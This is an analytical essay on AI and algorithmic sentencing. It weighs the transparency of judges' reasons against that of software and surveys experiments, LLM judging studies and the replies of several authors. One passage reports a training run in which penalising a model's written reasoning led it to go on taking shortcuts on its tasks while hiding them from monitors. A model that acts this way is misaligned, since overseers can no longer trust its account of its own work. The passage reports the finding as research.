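Reasons also affect how people feel about a decision, whoever makes it. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024), a study from the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods in Bonn, tested this on 4,250 people in Germany. Each participant read about three decisions by public authorities: where a refugee should live, whether a child got a daycare place and whether a student got into a master's course. Some read that a human had made the decisions and others that the process was fully automated. Participants rated the fairness of each decision on a seven-point scale.

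The letters announcing the decisions came in five versions. In the daycare case, one refused the place without explanation. Another added only that the authority had followed "the applicable regulations". A third stated the general rule for allocating places. The last two also applied the rule to the family. One said that the daycare centres the mother had named were full, and the other said that she could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away.

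The table shows how much each kind of reason raised the average rating across the three decisions, compared with a letter that gave no reasons.

| Reasons in the letter | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Applicable regulations" only | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General rule | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| Rule, and what would have changed the result | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| Rule, and why this application failed | +0.82 | +1.22 |

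When no reasons were given, people rated automated decisions about 0.58 points lower than human ones. With reasons specific to the case, the gap shrank by roughly two-thirds, to about 0.2 points. If the same is true of sentencing, courts could make algorithms much more acceptable by having them explain each sentence individually.

But people can find a decision acceptable without it being transparent. The researchers made up both the decisions and the letters, so the stated reasons could not match any actual ones, yet the ratings still rose. Even the phrase about applicable regulations helped, though it contained almost no information. For human decisions about university admission, it helped as much as the individual reasons did. Zerilli and colleagues mention a similar result from 1978, in which people were more willing to let someone jump the queue for a photocopier if she said she had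 to make copies.

In a second set of experiments, reported in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people to judge the fairness of decisions about sentences, bail and arbitration. The decisions were made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who had first seen an algorithm's recommendation. Adding the human reviewer removed the overall gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic decisions, though only part of it among Black liberals. This happened even when the human barely looked at the recommendation. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which a judge's signature could make people trust a flawed algorithm that nobody had really checked. The defendant would then know no more about his sentence than if the algorithm had decided it alone.

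### Language models that write their own reasons

Most of this debate is about software that returns a number, perhaps with a second program to explain it. Language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write out reasons as fluently as a judge, and often do so before answering.

Researchers have started to test language models on sentencing. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two invented cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average. The paper treats this closeness as a sign of accuracy, while accepting that nobody knows the correct sentence. By that measure, a program that always returned the average would be perfect, even if every judge shared the same prejudice. Comparing sentences also doesn't test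 whether anyone's reasons were true.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the war crimes appeal from Spamann and Klöhn's experiment. Precedent strongly influenced the model's decisions. Legally irrelevant facts swayed the human judges more than the model, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*. An opinion from GPT-4o that discussed precedent would therefore have been a better guide to its decision than the judges' opinions were to theirs.

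Other irrelevant things can influence a language model, though. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) found that changing the format of a question could lead models to very different conclusions about what a legal text meant. A model is unlikely to give the question's format as one of its reasons.

Training can also widen the gap between what a model writes and what it does. Google found an example while preparing Gemini 4 Argon, the model that Dragan and Popa (2026) present in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts, meaning getting a good score without doing the task as intended, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's safety documentation. During training, language about shortcuts fell by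 61 percent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. In a similar run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model went on mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

So the penalty led the model to stop mentioning shortcuts while it kept taking them. Appeals may have a similar effect on judges. An appeal court can overturn a sentence because the judge wrote down an improper reason, but it can seldom detect one she left out, so a judge who wants to avoid being overturned has an incentive to leave it out. The analogy is loose, because judges also have consciences and colleagues, but it suggests that checking stated reasons more strictly won't necessarily make those reasons more honest.

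Language models also weaken the contrast between people and software in the mindshaping reply. When a model reasons in writing before it answers, its earlier words influence what it writes next. Its reasons can therefore help produce the decision, unlike those of a separate program that explains a network afterwards. But they don't automatically bind the model in the next case, because it normally starts each case with no memory of the last. A court could include the earlier reasons in the model's input, but would have to test whether the model followed them.

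As with the burglary network, a court could also rerun a case with only the defendant's postcode changed. If the sentence changed but the written reasons did not mention the postcode, the court would know the reasons were incomplete. A model's reasons may be no more truthful than a judge's, but a court has a much better chance of finding out whether a model's reasons are true.

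## How other authors in the book answer

Sigrid van Wingerden and Mojca Plesničar reply to Chiao by name, and Frej Klem Thomsen points readers to his chapter without arguing against it. Jesper Ryberg, Thomas Petersen and John Zerilli address the same questions, though they don't mention him in their abstracts. None of them defends the transparency objection in its simple form, but they disagree with Chiao about what should replace it.

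### An improvement towards what?

Van Wingerden and Plesničar accept that a change can be worth making even if it only improves on existing practice, but they want an ideal to measure the improvement by. In *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, they therefore ask whether a human or a machine is better able to make a legitimate decision. Legitimacy here covers both a court's rightful authority and the public's belief that the court has it.

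Chiao can answer part of this. To call one option better than another, you need some standard, but you don't need to know the best option. Suppose two burglars with the same record commit the same crime, and one gets 14 months while the other gets 24. Someone with no idea of the right sentence could still say that treating them alike would be fairer. The objection is stronger when standards conflict. If a new method makes sentences more uniform but also harsher, nobody can say whether it is an improvement without deciding how much uniformity and severity each matter. Ryberg, in *Punishment and Artificial Intelligence*, fears that without better theories of punishment, courts will settle such questions on "ethically arbitrary grounds".

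Van Wingerden and Plesničar summarise their conclusions in a Leiden Law Blog post, *Would you rather be sentenced by a human or a machine?*. They rate simple if-then programs very highly on transparency, longer programs lower, and software that learns its own rules lowest. They rate machines well on consistency, but add that a machine that learns from past cases will repeat the biases of the judges who decided them.

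They think human judges do no better on either count, because judges are inconsistent and their explanations cover only the factors they considered consciously. "The judge's brain is in fact also a black box", they write. They therefore agree with Chiao that judges are opaque, though they reject his standard.

In their view, the human judge's advantage lies in conveying the moral message of a sentence. A court that punishes someone also tells him, the victim and everyone else that he did wrong. A judge can say this with empathy, as one moral agent to another. They argue that current AI can't, because it doesn't understand morality, and that it may never be able to. They add that many people prefer a human judge, especially when a decision involves symbolic values.

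Chiao's argument about transparency doesn't address the point about moral messages. A court could have software set the sentence and a judge explain it, but the judge would be defending a choice she hadn't made. But his premise weakens the human advantage, because part of the message is false if the judge's stated reasons aren't her actual ones. The public's preference for human judges is a weaker reason to favor them, since in experiments, giving individual reasons and adding human reviewers each narrowed the gap in perceived fairness.

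### Three ways to answer an objection

Thomsen observes that critics of automated sentencing usually claim that machines have a fault that human judges lack. A defender can deny the difference, reply that judges share the fault, or deny that the difference makes automated sentencing wrong. Chiao mostly argues that judges share the fault. When he says that an algorithm need only be intelligible in principle, he denies that it matters whether most people can understand it.

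Thomsen begins by denying the difference. He counts an algorithm as transparent if the relevant person can understand how it works, meaning that she can reliably predict its output for any input. The burglary formula passes this test easily. An algorithm can fail it because its details are inaccessible or too complex.

Thomsen argues that lack of access is avoidable. A sentencing algorithm need not come from a private company, and if it did, a court could insist on publication. He expects that publishing the whole model would be required before using it, as it is for sentencing guidelines. On this view, the trouble in *Loomis* came from a bad contract, not from the nature of algorithms.

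He attributes the software's complexity to the theory of just sentencing that it applies. A theory might include many factors, some of which change the importance of others. A judge who followed such a theory faithfully would be as hard to understand as software that did. If we would rather have judges simplify the theory so that defendants can understand their sentences, we can simplify the software in the same way.

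Thomsen only then makes Chiao's point that judges are opaque too. By contrast, a court can verify that software applied "the whole theory, and nothing but the theory" in every case. Thomsen concludes that the software may well be more transparent than the judge.

Thomsen's argument is convincing for the published, hand-written program he has in mind, but it only covers what happens after someone enters the facts. He accepts that software couldn't determine whether there were mitigating circumstances, so a judge would have to, and he can't conceive of a plausible system without substantial involvement from judges. Prosecutors would still choose the charge. A judge who disliked a defendant could refuse to find any mitigation, and the program would then apply the theory perfectly to her finding. The defendant would at least know exactly which finding to dispute and how much it had added to his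 sentence.

### Just sentences or typical ones

Thomsen wants people to write the rules by hand because he thinks machine learning is unsuited to sentencing. Someone who trains a program to predict rain can look up which days it rained. Court records show which sentences judges gave, but they don't show which ones were just, so someone who wants to train a program to give just sentences has nothing similar to look up.

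He also thinks many past sentences were unjust, because courts tend to punish too harshly, often by a wide margin. Several different views support this conclusion. For instance, long sentences may deter less crime than their defenders suppose, and some theories based on what offenders deserve set upper limits that courts exceed. A program that learned from past sentences would at best reproduce these injustices a little more efficiently and consistently. Relabelling the old cases as just or unjust before training wouldn't help, since anyone who could do that reliably would already have the theory the program was supposed to discover.

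Chiao's 2018 proposal to predict what a typical judge would decide conflicts directly with having a program apply the right theory of sentencing. If judges usually give 24 months for a certain burglary and the just sentence is 12, Chiao's system would recommend 24, while a program that applied the right theory would give 12.

Chiao could reply that nobody agrees on the right theory, but a court can find out what the typical sentence is. Predicting it would also reduce the differences between judges, which is an improvement by the comparative standard even if the average sentence stays too high. Thomsen calls training on past sentences "practically pointless", but it would help a defendant who would otherwise have faced the harshest judge, and hurt one who would have faced the most lenient.

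In *AI-assisted Penal Sentencing*, Andrei Poama of Leiden University raises the further objection of "epistemic free-riding" against proposals like Chiao's. The system does depend on judges thinking for themselves. If they all moved their sentences towards the prediction, later versions would learn more from earlier predictions and less from anyone's judgment of a case.

Thomsen responds to disagreement about theories by combining them. Suppose we give a 45 percent chance of being true to a theory that recommends 30 days in prison, 30 percent to one that recommends 180 days, and 25 percent to one that recommends 135 days. The weighted average is about 101 days. Thomsen offers this only as a simplified illustration, because on many theories a sentence that is too long is much worse than one that is too short, and a proper model would have to account for that.

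That adjustment could greatly change the result. The sentence with the smallest expected error is 135 days if each theory treats a day too many and a day too few as equally bad, but 30 days if each treats a day too many as twice as bad. A defendant could read the whole published program and not notice that the equal weighting had kept him in prison for an extra 105 days. Publication would let an expert find and challenge that assumption, which is a real advantage over a judge who balances the same theories in her head. But by Thomsen's own test, the program wouldn't be transparent to the defendant unless he could follow the calculation.

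Thomsen ultimately doubts that governments should try to automate sentencing at all, for political reasons. Politicians in many countries have won support by promising harsher punishment, and judges have used their discretion to soften the effect. A government that wrote the rules into software could make them as harsh as it liked, with no judge to moderate them. Chiao's proposal carries less of this risk, because a program trained on judges' decisions would also learn their leniency, and judges could still depart from its advice.

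### What valuing reasons commits us to

Thomsen and Chiao both compare the transparency of software with that of judges. In *Sentencing and Algorithmic Transparency*, Ryberg questions whether views about one have implications for the other. He argues that believing judges should give reasons doesn't commit someone to any view about algorithmic transparency.

Ryberg usefully asks what should be transparent and why. For instance, if judges give reasons so that defendants can appeal against factual mistakes, a defendant facing an algorithm may need to see the data it used about him, but not its weights. If the aim is to expose discrimination, the public may learn more from a table of the algorithm's errors by race than from its code. A judge who consults an algorithm can also still give her own reasons.

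This weakens the transparency objection, which assumes that an algorithm must offer whatever judges offer. But it also limits Chiao's reply, because showing that judges are opaque doesn't remove any reasons for algorithmic transparency that have nothing to do with judges. Ryberg thinks there are strong reasons for algorithmic transparency, although he complains that the field lacks empirical research.

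In *Sentencing and the Conflict Between Algorithmic Accuracy and Transparency* (2022), Ryberg and Petersen address a related and widely held assumption, that making an algorithm more transparent will make it less accurate, so courts have to choose between the two. They argue that such a conflict may have no real ethical significance, and that when it does, there may be ways to resolve it without trading one for the other.

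Chiao suspects that worries about unintelligible software are mostly worries about accuracy. Even if he is right, a court still has to ask what purpose the accuracy serves. An opaque tool might predict reoffending slightly better than a simple one, but only because it is better at predicting shoplifting. If the court wouldn't imprison anyone to prevent shoplifting, it loses nothing of moral importance by choosing the simple tool. Where the extra accuracy does matter, the court might be able to keep it by having independent experts inspect the opaque tool, or by paying someone to develop a simple model that performs as well.

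### Explaining a sentence and justifying it

Ryberg's question leads to the more basic question of whether a judge's stated reasons need to be her actual reasons. Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and Julian Savulescu argue in *Justifiability and AI* (2026) that the two need not match. They don't cite Chiao, but they share his view that the human mind is much like a black box and draw a more radical conclusion from it.

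Babic and his co-authors distinguish the reasons that move someone to act from the reasons that justify the act. In one of their examples, a man who may have caught a disease donates blood because the blood service will test it for him. His reason explains the donation but doesn't justify it, since he could have gone to his doctor without putting patients at risk. Programs such as LIME are meant to reveal what led a network to its decision, but they usually fail. Babic and his co-authors would have people ask instead whether the decision was justified.

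They think appeal courts already work this way. An appeal judge may suspect that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, is too favourable to the police, but she will still review the reasons in the written decision rather than try to discover the trial judge's real motives. Similarly, when a judge has to decide whether the phrase "navigable waters" in an American statute includes wetlands, the quality of her arguments doesn't depend on whether she personally wants to protect wetlands.

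On this view, a judge's stated reasons can justify a sentence even if something else produced it, and a person could justify a network's sentence in the same way. That would make both Chiao's premise and the transparency objection much less troubling. Babic and his co-authors say that people need a right to a justification rather than an explanation. They would leave the justifying to humans, because they doubt that machines can choose between competing values.

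But this is harder to accept for sentencing than for interpreting a statute, because the facts of a burglary might justify anything from 18 to 26 months. If a judge gives white burglars 18 months and black burglars 26, she can write sound reasons for every sentence, and each will survive an appeal. The black defendants have still suffered discrimination, and her reasons for giving them 26 months don't explain why they didn't get 18.

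In a footnote, Babic and his co-authors make an exception for bribery, which they call an extreme case. They accept that evidence of a bribe would matter to an appeal court, however good the trial judge's stated reasons were. But if a bribe can undermine a well-argued decision because of what it reveals about the judge's actual reasons, it is hard to see why racial bias couldn't.

Their best answer is to look at many cases together. They imagine a queue for kidney transplants in which an algorithm has put 50 older white patients in poor health ahead of 50 younger black patients in good health. They find it hard to see how that outcome could be justified, and nobody needs to know how the algorithm works to notice the problem. A court authority could look for similar patterns in a judge's sentences. But this requires many comparable cases, and it wouldn't reveal a prejudice that affected only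 one defendant.

*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) gives another reason not to settle for justifications. People may need an explanation most when a decision was unjustified, because then there is no good justification to give them. The paper also questions the comparison with medicine, which both Chiao and Babic's group use. Clinical trials show whether a treatment works, and doctors usually want what their patients want. Courts that punish people often lack such evidence and don't want what the defendant wants.

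The same paper replies to Zerilli and colleagues that legitimacy doesn't depend only on how well we can see into a decision-maker's mind. An explanation can also describe the procedures a judge followed and the evidence she used, and a court can record both even if she is wrong about what moved her. In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Peters (2022) reports a similar objection from the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure. Rules, colleagues and other checks surround human decisions and may make up for the limits of individual minds. If so, the fair comparison is between an algorithm and a whole court, not one judge.

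Chiao's premise can even support a demand for reasons. *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* suggests that people's habit of inventing explanations for their own decisions is a major reason the law came to require reviewable ones. Legal systems responded to opaque judges by adding safeguards, and they could respond to opaque software the same way. The paper also suggests that a black-box AI may be preferable to a black-box human, which is compatible with requiring such safeguards.

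### A judge with a tool

Zerilli's chapter considers judges and algorithms working together, as they do in most courts that use algorithms, rather than as alternatives. Researchers in "human factors", the study of how people work with technology, have long known that handing a task to a machine can change how people see themselves and their own abilities. People may trust the machine too readily (automation bias) or stop paying attention (complacency).

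Zerilli (2021) argues in *Algorithmic sentencing* that the findings are robust elsewhere but don't seem to carry over neatly to judges, who have their own incentives, aims and ideologies. If they did, an opaque tool could effectively decide sentences while a judge signed them.

Evidence from Pennsylvania supports Chiao. The state introduced a Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument in 2020, and *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) found that judges there overwhelmingly ignored its recommendations. The study points to how the courts were organised, including differences between counties in their use of pre-sentence investigations. A general distrust of algorithms doesn't explain the judges' behaviour, since even strong supporters of risk assessment criticised this tool.

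A tool's opacity can't do much harm if judges ignore the tool, but a defendant doesn't know whether his judge ignored it. Like Loomis, he faces an unexplained score and a judge who may not know how much it influenced the sentence. Giving the judge an algorithm can therefore leave the defendant with two sources of opacity instead of one.

The tool may also change which decisions a judge has to defend. *Escaping the “Interpreter’s Trap”* argues that a judge who departs from an algorithm's score, though formally free to do so, takes on the burden of justifying herself and the blame if things go wrong. Software that explains the score may not help her, because a list of influential factors isn't a legal reason for a sentence. A court could even out the burden by requiring judges to explain why they followed a score as well as why they rejected one.

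Such a rule might make good use of people's ability to act consistently with the reasons they state. Peters, who defends the mindshaping reply, compares a person alone with a machine alone, but allows that people might be able to check an understandable algorithm through their own reasoning. A judge who rejects a high score because the defendant has a steady job would then have some reason to treat the next employed defendant the same way. If the score were opaque, she couldn't tell whether the tool had already counted the job, and she might count it twice.

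Ryberg will return to these questions in *Punished by Algorithm*, which Oxford University Press plans to publish in January 2027 and describes as the first single-authored book on the ethics of using AI at sentencing. According to the announcement, the book will cover whether algorithms should be fully transparent, how this compares with "the opacity that can also characterize human decision-making", and whether AI could improve sentencing in imperfect courts. It will also examine the case for a national AI Sentencing Commission to oversee the use of AI at sentencing. Such a commission might take on some of the tasks Chiao would give to a specialist regulator.
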